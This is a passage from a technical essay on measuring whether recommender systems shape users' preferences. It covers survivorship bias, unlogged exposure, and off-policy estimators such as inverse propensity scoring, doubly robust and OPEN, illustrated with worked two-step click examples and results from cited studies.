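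That is consistent with Amazon making it harder for people to change their tastes, but Rystrøm says the study found no "smoking gun". Amazon's recommender probably learns more from purchases and browsing than from ratings, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of what it does. The early years have few observations, so each one strongly affects the trend. The data contain 84,806 exits by about 51,000 people, an average of fewer than two per person. The trend must therefore come largely from comparing different people in different years, and Amazon's customers changed a great deal over that time.

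The measure also leaves out anyone who never completed an exit, so it can rise even when leaving becomes easier. For example, two users might face barriers of 10 and 40. Under the old system only the first leaves, so the average recorded barrier is 10. A new system cuts the barriers to 8 and 32. Now both users leave, and the average rises to 20.

### Users who stop using the service

Those 51,000 people were about one in 300 of the users in the Amazon data. The MovieLens study also included only people who stayed long enough to fill several blocks of ratings. Studies of long histories leave out users who quit early, some of whom may have quit because of what the system showed them.

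Suppose an app's 100 users each click 20 per cent of the celebrity clips they are shown, and the app begins to show them many more. Sixty of them come to enjoy the clips and click 25 per cent. The other 40 get sick of them, would click only 5 per cent, and delete the app. The log shows a rise from 20 to 25 per cent because it covers only the users who stayed, while the rate across all 100 people has fallen to 17 per cent.

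This problem, called survivorship, remains even if the analyst follows the same individuals. The log correctly records a change in the 60 who stayed, but the 40 who left might not have changed in the same way. Without an assumption about those 40, their missing rates could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, which puts the average for the whole group between 15 and 55 per cent. The starting rate of 20 per cent is in that range, so the analyst can't tell from the log whether the average taste rose or fell.

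If people who received a lot of celebrity news left more often than similar people who received little, that would be a reason to distrust the apparent enthusiasm of those who stayed. A study of preference trends should at least report how many users dropped out and what they had seen beforehand.

### Clicks that no recorded recommendation explains

The public MovieLens and Amazon data contain no record of what the system recommended, and even a platform's internal records may cover only part of what its users saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* examined a mobile news app's internal records from January to June 2026. It matched 17,232 clicks to articles, and 11,440 of these came on days when the user had a recorded recommendation list. Only 11.29 per cent of those 11,440 clicks were on an article in that day's list.

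Many of those matches were probably coincidences. Given the articles the app was recommending to all users that day, about 9.13 per cent of the clicks would have matched by chance. The observed rate was 2.16 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.64 to 4.37. The logs also don't record the order of events within a day, so the app may have generated a matching list after the reader opened the article. When the audit counted any article on the user's lists during the six months, even after the click, the figure was 14.37 per cent of all matched clicks.

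Most matched clicks came from outside the recommender, with 65.4 per cent from headline sections and 14.0 per cent from category pages. The untraced clicks don't show that the recommender had little influence, because the logs don't fully record what appeared in the rest of the app.

Exposure missing from the log can make an effect look too small or too large. Suppose each politics headline a reader sees raises her later chance of clicking politics by half a percentage point. An app shows readers A and B 20 politics headlines each without logging them, and shows A two more as logged recommendations. A's chance rises by 11 points and B's by 10. B appears unexposed in the log, so an analyst who compares the two finds a difference of one point and misses most of the app's effect on both readers.

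Now suppose A follows an election and sees 40 headlines as well as the two recommendations. Her chance rises by 21 points, and B's by 10. The analyst sees that A had two more recommendations and a rise 11 points larger, and so attributes 5.5 points to each recommendation, eleven times its true effect. The election is a hidden confounder because it affects both what A saw and what she wanted to read.

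The audit also shows that a measure of diversity can easily mislead when sample sizes differ. Readers' clicks were less varied than their recommendations, by an average of 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. But readers had many more recommendations than clicks, and a smaller sample tends to contain fewer categories. When the audit compared equal numbers of each, the gap was only 0.032 among readers with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. A different measure, of how concentrated clicks were in a few categories, still showed a gap. Any study of diversity over time has to allow for changes in how many items people click or rate, which the MovieLens study did by using blocks of ten ratings.

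### Checking clicks against what people say they want

The news app also asks readers to choose the categories that interest them. Among 698 readers with both a profile and matched clicks, 77 per cent had chosen the category they clicked most, but the figure was still 62 per cent when the audit shuffled the profiles among readers. The overlap between chosen categories and each reader's three most clicked categories averaged 0.23, where 1 would mean identical sets, compared with 0.16 after shuffling. Readers' stated interests helped to predict their clicks but left much of their reading unexplained.

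Stated preferences are most useful when a platform records them repeatedly. If Ines clicks more celebrity news each month while asking the app for less of it, her clicks are poor evidence that she has come to want it. If she also asks for more of it, a real change of taste is more plausible, though the app may have shaped both her requests and her clicks. This comparison was not possible in the news audit, which had only each reader's current profile.

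Newer controls could supply the missing history. Trattner reports that Meta announced Facebook controls in October 2026 that let people describe their interests in their own words, and that TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters. A dated request to see less of a topic, together with a record of what the system then showed and what the person clicked, would be much more informative than clicks alone. These records would still leave out people who never open the settings, and a request doesn't always reflect taste. Someone who asks for fewer disaster videos may still want to read about disasters in a local newspaper.

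### Choosing what to test

Few experiments run as long as ordinary logs, which in Amazon's case cover two decades. That length matters if tastes form as slowly as Knight argues. A long trend can show when a change began, which users it affected and whether it lasted, but not what caused it. To investigate the cause, researchers can check whether the timing fits a change in the policy, or whether the same trend appears among people who had little contact with the policy.

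Logs that include recommendations can also reveal suspicious sequences like the one Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender produced. An analyst could search real logs for users who received many unpopular items on one topic and later clicked more on another. An ordinary system trying out unfamiliar topics might produce the same pattern, so a match would only be a reason to run an experiment or look for the pattern in logs that include randomly chosen items, such as KuaiRand.

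## Reweighting logged clicks to test for effects of past recommendations

When a policy draws its recommendations at random, each draw is a small experiment, even if the probabilities are unequal. Two users with the same history can get different clips by chance. If the log includes the probabilities, called propensities, an analyst can use these chance differences to estimate how another policy would have performed and to check whether an earlier recommendation changed a later response.

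Suppose an app shows each user one clip at each of two steps, choosing A or B with probability 0.5 each time. Users respond as follows.

| First clip | Second clip | Share of users | Click rate, step one | Click rate, step two | Clicks per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| A | B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | A | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

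Seeing A once raises a user's chance of clicking A the next time from 0.20 to 0.50. The click rate for B is 0.30 regardless of what the user saw before. Over two recommendations, a policy that always shows A would therefore get 0.70 clicks per user, and one that always shows B would get 0.60.

### Weighting one choice at a time

Inverse propensity scoring estimates the value of a target policy π from n rows recorded under a logging policy π₀:

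V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

Here xᵢ is the context, aᵢ the item shown and rᵢ the reward. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. The logging policy shows item a with probability π₀(a | x), so on average the item contributes π₀ × (π/π₀) times its reward. The π₀ cancels, which leaves what the item would contribute under the target policy.

To evaluate "always A" in the example, the analyst gives each row with A a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each row with B a weight of 0. At step one the estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 0.20 = 0.20. At step two, half the users who got A had seen A before and half had seen B, so their average click rate is 0.35 and the total is 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.60 for "always B", so an analyst who treats each step as a separate bandit problem would choose "always B", which actually gets fewer clicks.

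Adding the previous clip to the context doesn't fix this. The analyst could then see that A's click rate is 0.50 after A and 0.20 after B, but would still average the two rates over the users in the log. Half of those users saw B first, and none would under "always A". The 0.35 average correctly estimates A's click rate at step two when the logging policy chooses the first clip.

### Weighting the whole history

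To evaluate a policy over several steps, the analyst has to weight the sequence of choices, or trajectory. Write ρₜ for the importance weight at step t, and ρ₁:ₜ for the product of the weights from step 1 to step t. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the whole-trajectory estimate for one user as

ρ₁:H × (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H),

where H is the number of steps and γ the discount factor. The analyst averages this over all users.

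The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the probabilities of the user's responses. Given the same history, the response probabilities are the same under either policy, so they cancel in the ratio. The analyst can therefore allow tastes to depend on everything the user has seen without knowing what form that dependence takes.

With γ = 1, the estimate for "always A" gives a weight of 2 × 2 = 4 to users who saw A twice and 0 to everyone else. The result is 0.25 × 4 × 0.70 = 0.70, which is correct. The estimate for "always B" is also correct, at 0.60.

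The per-decision form gives each reward only the weights up to its own step:

r₁ρ₁ + γr₂ρ₁:₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_Hρ₁:H

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial that credits this form to work by Precup in 2000, explains that a reward cannot depend on choices the policy makes later, so the weights for those choices only add noise. In the example, the step-one clicks of everyone who saw A first now count, including those who then saw B. The estimate is still 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70. If a user's two clicks are independent given the clips, the variance per user falls from 3.11 to 2.31, and the standard error with 10,000 users falls from about 0.018 to 0.015.

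### Adding a model of the response

Another way to evaluate a policy is to fit a model of how users respond and use it to calculate the policy's reward. These estimates tend to have low variance, but they are biased if the model is wrong. Jiang and Li point out that the size of this bias is hard to determine from the data.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For a single choice, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, use

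V̂(x) + ρ [r − R̂(x, a)],

where R̂ is the reward the model predicts for the item shown, and V̂ is its prediction for the target policy. Jiang and Li extend this to sequences by applying it at every step, working backwards from the last:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [rₜ + γ DRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here s is the user's state, Q̂ is the model's prediction of the total reward from this step onward, and DR is zero after the last step.

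Suppose the model makes the same mistake as the bandit analysis and predicts 0.35 for A at step two whatever came before. The estimate for "always A" then starts at 0.55. Among users who saw A twice, the step-two click rate is 0.50, which is 0.15 above the prediction. These users make up a quarter of the log and each have a weight of 4, so the correction raises the estimate by 0.15, to 0.70.

The correction also averages zero if the model is right, even when the propensities are wrong. The estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it needs only one of the two to be right. When the propensities are known, its main advantage is lower variance. In the example, the variance per user falls from 2.31 to 1.39 with the wrong model and to 1.32 with a perfect one.

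One of Jiang and Li's tests involved choosing e-mails to send to potential charity donors over 22 steps. No true values were available, so they fitted a simulator to real donation records and treated it as the truth. A variant of the doubly robust estimator did best, but it relied on the assumption that its model of how donors change from step to step was correct. That assumption was almost true here because Jiang and Li had fitted this model in the same way as the simulator. An analyst trying to find out how users change cannot assume that their model of those changes is correct.

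### The same item after two histories

The per-decision, trajectory and doubly robust estimators all correctly estimate the value of "always A" as 0.70. A platform using any of them would therefore choose A and count the change in taste as part of its success.

Of the 0.70 clicks, 0.20 come from step one, and another 0.20 would come from step two even if users hadn't seen A before. The remaining 0.30 occur only because the app showed them A first. Without the shift, "always A" would get 0.40 clicks, fewer than "always B".

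An analyst who looked only at the two totals couldn't tell whether a group's taste had changed. If another group of users clicked A at a rate of 0.35 and B at a rate of 0.30 at both steps, whatever they had seen before, "always A" would again get 0.70 and "always B" 0.60.

A test for shaping should instead fix the item and vary what came before it. Call the fixed item the probe, and let Y₂(h, p) be a user's response to probe p at step two after seeing h at step one. The quantity to estimate is

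Δ = E[Y₂(A, A)] − E[Y₂(B, A)].

In the example, this difference is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, and in the group with fixed tastes it is 0. The app has to show the probe in the same position and at the same size after both histories.

Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects*, study a general class of such comparisons, which they call lag-p dynamic causal effects. The probe comparison is a case with a lag of one step. Their estimator divides each response by the probability of the sequence that produced it:

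Δ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ [1(i saw A, A)/0.25 − 1(i saw B, A)/0.25]

The indicator 1(·) is 1 for users with that sequence and 0 for everyone else. With 10,000 users, the standard error is at most about 0.017, so a difference of 0.30 would be easy to detect.

The estimator is unbiased if three conditions hold. Both sequences must have some chance of occurring, one user's recommendations must not affect another's responses, and the random draws may depend on the user's recorded past but not on unrecorded facts about how the user would respond. The policy may therefore adapt to recorded clicks. The second condition would fail if, for example, people who saw A sent it to friends who had seen B.

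Bojinov and colleagues also describe an exact test of the hypothesis that the sequence makes no difference to anyone. If the hypothesis is true, each user would have responded the same way to any other sequence, so the analyst can redraw the sequences at random and see how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. To test only whether the first clip matters, the analyst could take the users who saw A at step two and shuffle the labels recording which clip they saw first. Simple shuffling works here because the app chose each clip by an independent coin toss. If the second choice depended on the first click, the analyst would have to redraw using the recorded propensities.

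The second probe, B, gets 0.30 after either clip, so A did not simply make users more willing to click on anything. The test doesn't show whether the change lasts, and a user might click A again because she recognises it or wants to finish it. Testing after a longer gap, or with a similar clip she hasn't seen, would give better evidence of a change in taste.

The analyst also has to decide how to handle users who leave before the probe appears. If A drives some people away, comparing only those who remain introduces survivorship bias. Counting the missing clicks as zero keeps the groups comparable, but the result then reflects departures as well as tastes. If the app selects a clip that the user never sees, the estimate measures the effect of selecting the clip rather than seeing it. *Finite Population Inference for Factorial Designs and Panel Experiments with Imperfect Compliance* (2026)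 develops estimators for such cases. In its simulations with 1,000 units and two periods, these estimators performed well, while a standard regression method performed poorly when effects changed over time.

A common regression gives each user a separate baseline and estimates the immediate effect of what the user saw. Bojinov and colleagues prove that this estimate mixes the immediate effect with later ones if earlier exposures affect later responses and exposures are correlated over time. Recommendations usually are, since a system that shows someone football today is likely to do so tomorrow.

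Bojinov and colleagues applied their method to an experiment in which people played many short prisoner's dilemma games with randomly varied payoffs. They found suggestive evidence that the payoffs in earlier games affected cooperation in later ones, possibly because players were learning. Cooperation in a laboratory game is very different from a taste for video clips, but the experiment has the random exposure and repeated responses from the same person that the probe test needs.

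The analyst can also use the probe difference to estimate exploitation. A policy that shows A first and then shows it again with probability q gains 0.30q clicks from the shift.

### A log that always showed A

Suppose the app always showed A at both steps, and the click rate was 0.20 at step one and 0.50 at step two. Every user has a weight of 1, so the estimate of 0.70 for "always A" is correct and very precise. But the rise could have come from seeing A (shaping) or from something that made A more popular with everyone that day (drift). We can't tell which from this log, because no user saw B first.

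A program might return a number anyway. No trajectory matches "always B", so every importance weight for it is zero, and so is the estimated reward. The program would treat the missing group's click rate as zero, so the probe comparison would give 0.50 − 0 = 0.50.

Support can fail even when a policy appears to randomise. Large recommenders usually have a candidate generator that selects a small set of items from the catalogue and a ranker that chooses among them. If the generator leaves out celebrity clips for football fans, randomising the ranker will never show them one.

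This could easily spoil a probe test. Suppose the generator retrieves celebrity clips only for people who have recently seen one. Users who saw A first can get A again, but users who saw B first cannot, so the log lacks the comparison group. Such gaps are more likely the more strongly a generator adapts to what users have seen.

*CASP* (Chapagain, 2026) studies how to choose between two-stage policies when the log may not support the estimates. It scores each policy by its doubly robust estimate minus a penalty for weak support, which is proportional to the average squared importance weight. Chapagain calls this average the support burden. The calculation covers every generator and item the policy might choose, including those that never appear in the log.

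Chapagain tested this on MovieLens ratings with four generators, including one that retrieved popular films and one that retrieved obscure ones. Choosing policies by their doubly robust estimate alone gave an average estimated value of 0.888, compared with 0.831 for CASP. But the policies chosen by estimate alone, and those chosen by two other methods with high estimates, put about 64 to 66 per cent of their probability on choices the logging policy could not have made.

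The usual checks did not reveal the problem. Effective sample size, the number of equally weighted rows that would be as informative as the weighted ones, was 352 for the policies with the higher estimates and 213 for CASP's choices, so the unsupported estimates looked more reliable. The largest weight was about 78 for both. Both measures are calculated only from rows in the log, so they don't account for choices that never occurred there.

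Chapagain's experiment shows that an analyst should compare the target policy with the full list of items the generator could have supplied. For a probe test, the analyst has to do this separately for each history. Chapagain had to construct an artificial logging policy, so the experiment doesn't show how the selected policies would have performed with real users.

### Weights that double at every step

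If the app keeps choosing between A and B by coin toss, the weight on users who saw only A doubles at each step, reaching 4 after two steps, 32 after five and 1,024 after ten. Among 10,000 users, about 2,500 see A at both of the first two steps, but only about 10 users see it at all ten steps.

The estimated click rate at the tenth step after nine showings of A would therefore be based on data from ten people. If the true rate were 0.50, the standard error of the weighted estimate would be about 0.23. Reducing that error to 0.01 would take roughly five million users. A real policy chooses among far more than two items, so its weights can grow much faster.

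Doubly robust estimation helps, but Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when a user's response may depend on the entire history and the analyst assumes nothing about how. The bound includes the squared weights, so it too can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the two-step example it is 1.32, which is the variance of the doubly robust estimator with a perfect model. A better estimate over a long history would require assumptions about how tastes change, such as that only the last few recommendations matter.

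Analysts often accept some bias to reduce the variance. They can do this by clipping the weights, which means lowering any weight above a chosen limit to that limit. With a limit of 2 in the example, the per-decision estimate for "always A" becomes 0.20 + 0.25 × 2 × 0.50 = 0.45. The estimate for "always B" is also 0.45, and the estimated shift falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Clipping reduces the influence of rare, long sequences, where the effects of sustained exposure would appear.

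Weighted importance sampling divides the result by the average weight. In the example, this amounts to taking the click rate among users with the matching history, and an estimate from ten people is still less precise than one from 2,500. The method is biased in small samples but approaches the right answer as the data grow. Jiang and Li report that its per-decision version is considered the most practical of the estimators that use weights alone.

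The analyst can also ask a narrower question, whether the first clip affects the response to A at step ten when the eight clips in between vary as they did in the log. Bojinov and colleagues' definitions allow effects to be averaged over the intervening clips in this way. Only the first clip and the probe then need to match, so the weight stays at 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4, however long the gap. This estimates the effect of one early exposure amid ordinary recommendations, which may be too small to detect even if months of exposure would have a large effect.

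### Propensities that are wrong

Suppose the log records every propensity as 0.5, but a software fault made the app choose A with probability 0.6. About 36 per cent of users see A twice, but the analyst still gives them a weight of 4. The per-decision estimate for "always A" is then 0.96 instead of 0.70, and the estimate for "always B" is 0.43 instead of 0.60. The estimated shift rises from 0.30 to 0.53.

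Errors in the propensities multiply over time, so a small error at each step can become a large one over a long trajectory. After ten steps, users who saw only A would be about six times as common as the recorded propensities imply.

If the fault affected everyone equally, dividing by the average weight for each sequence would correct it and bring the estimated shift back to 0.30. Estimated propensities can even be better than the true ones. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites work by Hanna and colleagues in which estimating the logging policy from the same data gave a lower average squared error than using the true policy. A likely reason is that estimated propensities correct for chance imbalances, such as 2,600 users seeing A twice when the expected number was 2,500.

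Reweighting works only if the analyst can model the logging policy well. *Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* (2020) offers an estimator for when many recorded variables might matter and the analyst doesn't know which ones do. It had smaller errors than existing methods when applied to ad design. It would not help if the policy used information missing from the log, which is a form of hidden confounding.

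### Training a policy on reweighted clicks

Platforms also use importance weights to train new policies from old logs. REINFORCE, the algorithm behind Krueger and colleagues' simple myopic learner, needs no weights if the policy learns from its own recommendations. If the data come from an older policy, items that policy showed often will have too much influence unless the data are reweighted.

A simulation by Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), illustrates this with ten items, numbered 1 to 10, whose rewards equal their numbers. The logging policy showed item 1 most often and item 10 least. Without a correction, the new policy learned to show each item with probability proportional to its reward times its logging probability, so it showed the middle items most often and item 10 less than 5 per cent of the time. With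 importance weights, it learned to choose item 10, which has the highest reward.

The corrected update follows the gradient

∇J = E_π₀ [Σₜ γᵗ wₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where Rₜ is the total discounted reward from step t on, wₜ is an importance weight, and the last term is the change in the policy's settings that would make the recorded action more likely. The average is over the logging policy's data. Chen and colleagues used this approach at YouTube, where the system chose among millions of items. To keep the variance down, they included only the weight for the current action and left out those for later ones.

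In the two-step example, this shortcut still rewards shaping. When A is shown first, the logging policy's random second choice averages 0.40 clicks, for a total of 0.60. The total after B is 0.55, so training favours A, the choice that changes the user's taste, by 0.05 at step one. If the new policy has already learned to show A after A and B after B, the more accurate correction, which includes the later weight, gives totals of 0.70 and 0.60 and doubles A's advantage to 0.10.

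In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (July 2026), Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues include up to ten weights. They trained a music recommender on Yambda-5B, a public dataset of five billion interactions. A session is an unbroken run of recommended tracks. The reward for each track is 1 for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track that the user played, and γ is 0.9.

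The dataset did not include the logging policy's propensities, so Matveev and colleagues trained a model to estimate them. They also trained a model of user feedback for the doubly robust estimates. They then used the final week of data to compare REINFORCE with two systems trained without long-term reward.

| Policy | Per-decision importance sampling | User model alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
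| Predict the next track | 1.3065 | 0.5279 | 0.6046 |
| Predict the next liked or fully played track | 1.3317 | 0.5384 | 0.6184 |
| REINFORCE | 1.4677 | 0.5395 | 0.6306 |

REINFORCE ranked first on every measure. But the importance-sampling estimates are more than twice the average reward that the logging policy actually earned, which was 0.5855 per session. Matveev and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to clipped weights and errors in the estimated logging policy.

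Errors in the estimated propensities are the more likely cause of estimates that are too high. If the propensity model assigned too little probability to the tracks in the log, their importance weights would be too large, as in the example with the software fault. Clipping can't explain the high estimates because it only lowers weights, and since the rewards are never negative, lowering a weight can only lower the result.

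The result for the system that predicts the next track supports this explanation. That system is trained to imitate the logging policy, so it should perform roughly as well as that policy, but its importance-sampling estimate is 1.3065.

The actual value of the new policies is unknown, because Matveev and colleagues did not test them with users. They note that the doubly robust estimates are close to the logging policy's reward, but that is only a rough check, since a better policy should have a higher reward. The gap between REINFORCE and next-track prediction is about 4 per cent on the doubly robust measure, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for it. The benefit of including more weights is smaller still, with estimates of 0.6250 for one weight, 0.6306 for ten and 0.6295 for fifteen.

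*Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) reports similar difficulties with corrected training. The corrections needed clipping and smoothing, and noise and variance increased when logging policies rarely showed most items.

Matveev and colleagues' reward also does not identify the cause of any improvement. The policy might find tracks that listeners already like, or it might play something early in a session that makes them like later tracks more. Either would raise the session total. To separate them, an analyst would have to compare responses to the same track after different openings, with reliable propensities for each.

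## Estimators for preferences that change while the data are collected

The reweighting estimators allow a user's response to depend on everything she has seen, but they treat users' histories as repeated draws from the same source. They therefore assume that someone who joins in January and someone who joins in June would respond alike if the app showed them the same clips in the same order, which fails if a World Cup starts in June. Estimators that weight one choice at a time make the stronger assumption that the chance of a click on a given item in a given context is the same throughout the log.

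*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of non-stationarity. Outside events cause passive non-stationarity, and the system's own past actions cause active non-stationarity. Both often occur at once. For example, a social media user's partisan bias may respond to political events and to the posts the recommender chose.

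To define the difference, let Jᵢ(π) be the reward that policy π would earn in period i. Change is passive if, for any two policies a and b that might have run in that period,

Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π); a ran) = Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π); b ran).

Let π be a policy that always offers the same clip in the same way to the same people. Its reward measures their preference for the clip, and if the two sides of the equation differ, the policy that ran has shaped that preference. Telling active from passive change is therefore the same problem as detecting preference shaping. A log from a single policy that never randomised provides only one of the two sides.

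### Bandits whose rewards depend on past showings

Bandit researchers have studied both cases. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) explains that an item's reward in a "rested" bandit changes only when the system shows the item, while rewards in a "restless" bandit change regardless of what the system shows.

The simplest rested models count showings. After n showings, the click rate might be

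r(n) = r∞ + (r₀ − r∞) dⁿ,

where r₀ is the starting rate, r∞ is the rate after very many showings, and d, between 0 and 1, sets the speed. If r∞ is below r₀, the item wears out, and if it is above r₀, repetition builds a taste. Nothing recovers in this model, so a song that a listener tired of in March is still stale in December.

Other models use the number of rounds m since the last showing, for instance

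r(m) = r₀ (1 − dᵐ).

With d = 0.5, a song has half its appeal one round after the listener hears it and seven eighths after three rounds. In this model, though, a song loses as much appeal after one play as after ten in a row.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* avoids both problems by giving each item a satiation level that rises with every showing and fades in between, with some random variation. Without the random part, a simple system of this kind is

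rₜ = b − λsₜ, with sₜ₊₁ = γ(sₜ + uₜ).

Here b is the baseline click rate, s is satiation, and u is 1 if the system shows the item and 0 if not. γ is the share of satiation that carries over from one round to the next, and λ is the effect of satiation on clicks. With b = 0.40, λ = 0.20 and γ = 0.5, showing the item every round lowers its click rate from 0.40 to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.225, and eventually to about 0.20. If the system then stops showing the item, the click rate rises to 0.30 after one round and 0.35 after two.

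An analyst could fit such a model to a log with randomised showings and test whether λ differs from zero. Without randomisation, the estimate of λ would also reflect the system's tendency to play a song when the listener is already in the mood for it. These formulas also use only an item's own history, so they would miss the effect in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where showing right-wing items increased clicks on left-wing ones.

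### Discarding old data

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019), in *When People Change their Mind*, assume nothing about why responses change, only that they change slowly. If Vₜ is the target policy's value at time t, they require

|Vₛ − Vₜ| ≤ k|s − t|,

so the value moves by at most k per step. Ordinary inverse propensity scoring averages over the whole log, including rows that no longer describe anyone, and its bias can reach k(t − 1)/2. Jagerman and colleagues propose using only the last τ rows:

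V̂ₜ = (1/τ) Σ ρᵢrᵢ, summed over those rows,

where ρᵢ is the importance weight. The bias is then at most k(τ − 1)/2, however long the log, but the variance is proportional to 1/τ. If k is one millionth, a log of a million rows could be off by 0.5, and a window of 10,000 rows by only 0.005. Their other estimator keeps every row but multiplies its weight by αᵗ⁻ⁱ, with α just below 1, so that old rows gradually stop counting.

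They tested both on simulations built from LastFM listening records and Delicious bookmarks. They sorted real users into ten groups and created an artificial user whose tastes changed from those of one group to those of the next. The mean squared errors on LastFM, multiplied by 1,000, were as follows.

| Change in tastes | All data | Sliding window | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 6.03 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
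| Abrupt | 7.79 | 3.04 | 2.98 |
| None | 1.18 | 1.66 | 1.41 |

The pattern was the same on the Delicious dataset. Jagerman and colleagues picked the window length that minimised the error against the simulator's true values, which a platform would not have. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) reports that even a short window can leave enough bias to invalidate the confidence interval.

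*Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) describes earlier bandit work that handles tastes that jump between stable periods by monitoring rewards with a change-point detector. Such a detector could flag a jump in Ines's click rate, but it would do so whether an election or her feed caused the jump.

The artificial user's tastes changed on a schedule regardless of what the simulated system recommended, so the experiment covers only passive change. When change is active, using only recent data does not solve the problem. In the two-step example, even the latest step of the log gives "always A" a click rate of 0.35 instead of 0.50. However short the window, its data come from people whom the logging policy has shaped, and the target policy would have shaped them differently.

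### Forecasting from the calendar

A platform choosing a policy usually wants to know how well the policy will perform next month. Prognosticator, an earlier method by Chandak, estimates the policy's value in each past period, fits a curve to those estimates and extends the curve into the future.

Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, instead look for past dates that resemble the future one. They give each time t a label φ(t), such as the day of the week, and split the expected reward for item a in context x into two parts:

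q(x, t, a) = g(x, φ(t), a) + h(x, t, a).

The part g returns whenever the label does, and h is whatever remains. For a future time t′, their estimator averages

[1(φ(tᵢ) = φ(t′)) / p(φ(t′))] ρᵢ [rᵢ − f̂(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)] + f̂(xᵢ, t′, π)

over the log. Here p(φ(t′)) is the share of the log with the same label as t′, f̂ is a model of the reward, and f̂(xᵢ, t′, π) is its average prediction for the target policy's choices. To forecast next Saturday, the correction gives rows from past Saturdays an extra weight of about 7 and ignores other days. The method needs the usual support condition and at least some past data with the right label. Any bias then comes from h, and it disappears if the model correctly predicts how h differs between past Saturdays and the next one.

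Shimizu and colleagues also used the estimator to train policies on a month of Kuaishou data from 2020, with 100 videos and a reward of watch time divided by video length. For the following month, the policy with a tuned label had an estimated value of 1.67, compared with 1.60 when the label was the day of the week, 1.48 for a policy based on reward regression and 1.39 for Prognosticator. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 0.63 for the best policy and 0.31 for the regression policy, so the 0.19 gap between them is weak evidence that the new method is better. The values are off-policy estimates, since no user saw these policies' recommendations.

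A shaped preference would fall into h. If a run of celebrity clips changes Ines's tastes, that change happens once and does not recur every Saturday. The reward function also has a single value for each user, date and item, whichever policy ran before that date, so it cannot represent the target policy changing people's tastes before the target date.

### OPEN, step by step

Chandak and colleagues designed OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains) to handle active change. Their toy example is a robot that earns 8 a day by walking and 10 by running. Running wears out its motors, which slightly reduces later earnings from both. A method built for passive change treats the decline as external. Because running always earns more than walking on a given day, the method favours running every day, which makes the damage worse.

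OPEN allows responses to change but assumes that the rule by which they change is fixed. In symbols,

Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Mᵢ; π′ ran) = Pr(Jᵢ₊₁(π) | Jᵢ(π); π′ ran),

where Mᵢ is the full state of the environment in period i, including users' tastes. Anyone who knew how well π performs now, and which policy runs in the meantime, could predict its next performance as well as someone who knew everything about the users. A looser version uses several past performances.

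OPEN first estimates how the target policy would have performed in each past period if it had been used only in that period. It computes this estimate, Ĵᵢ, with per-decision importance sampling within the period.

These estimates can't yet reveal how performance changes when the target policy is running. If the robot mostly ran while the log was being recorded, the estimates for walking decline too, because of the running. So OPEN applies a further counterfactual correction and multiplies the next period's estimate by ρᵢ, the importance weight for everything the logging policy did in period i:

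Yᵢ = ρᵢ Ĵᵢ₊₁.

Chandak and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average of Yᵢ equals the expected performance if the target policy runs in both periods. If each step of the two-step example is a period, the uncorrected estimate for "always A" at step two averages 0.35, and the corrected estimate averages 0.50.

The weights cover only two neighbouring periods. If a fair coin toss chooses the action in each period, they never exceed 4, whereas weights for a ten-step trajectory can reach 1,024. To predict further ahead, OPEN learns the rule of change from pairs of neighbouring periods and applies it repeatedly, which is valid only if the rule stays the same over time.

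The past performances are noisy estimates, and this noise can bias the fitted rule. Suppose the rule has the form Jᵢ₊₁ = θJᵢ, and a user clicks with probability 0.5 in every period, so the true θ is 1. The log has one click or non-click per period, and the logging and target policies are the same, so every weight is 1 and each Ĵ is 0 or 1. Ordinary least squares divides the average of ĴᵢĴᵢ₊₁, which is 0.25, by the average of Ĵᵢ², which is 0.5. The fitted θ is 0.5, and logging more periods would not correct it, so the forecast has the user's click rate halving every period although the true rate is constant.

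OPEN corrects this with an instrument, a variable that is related to the true performance but not to the noise in its estimate. It uses the previous period's estimate. In the linear case,

θ̂ = Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁Yᵢ / Σ Ĵᵢ₋₁Ĵᵢ.

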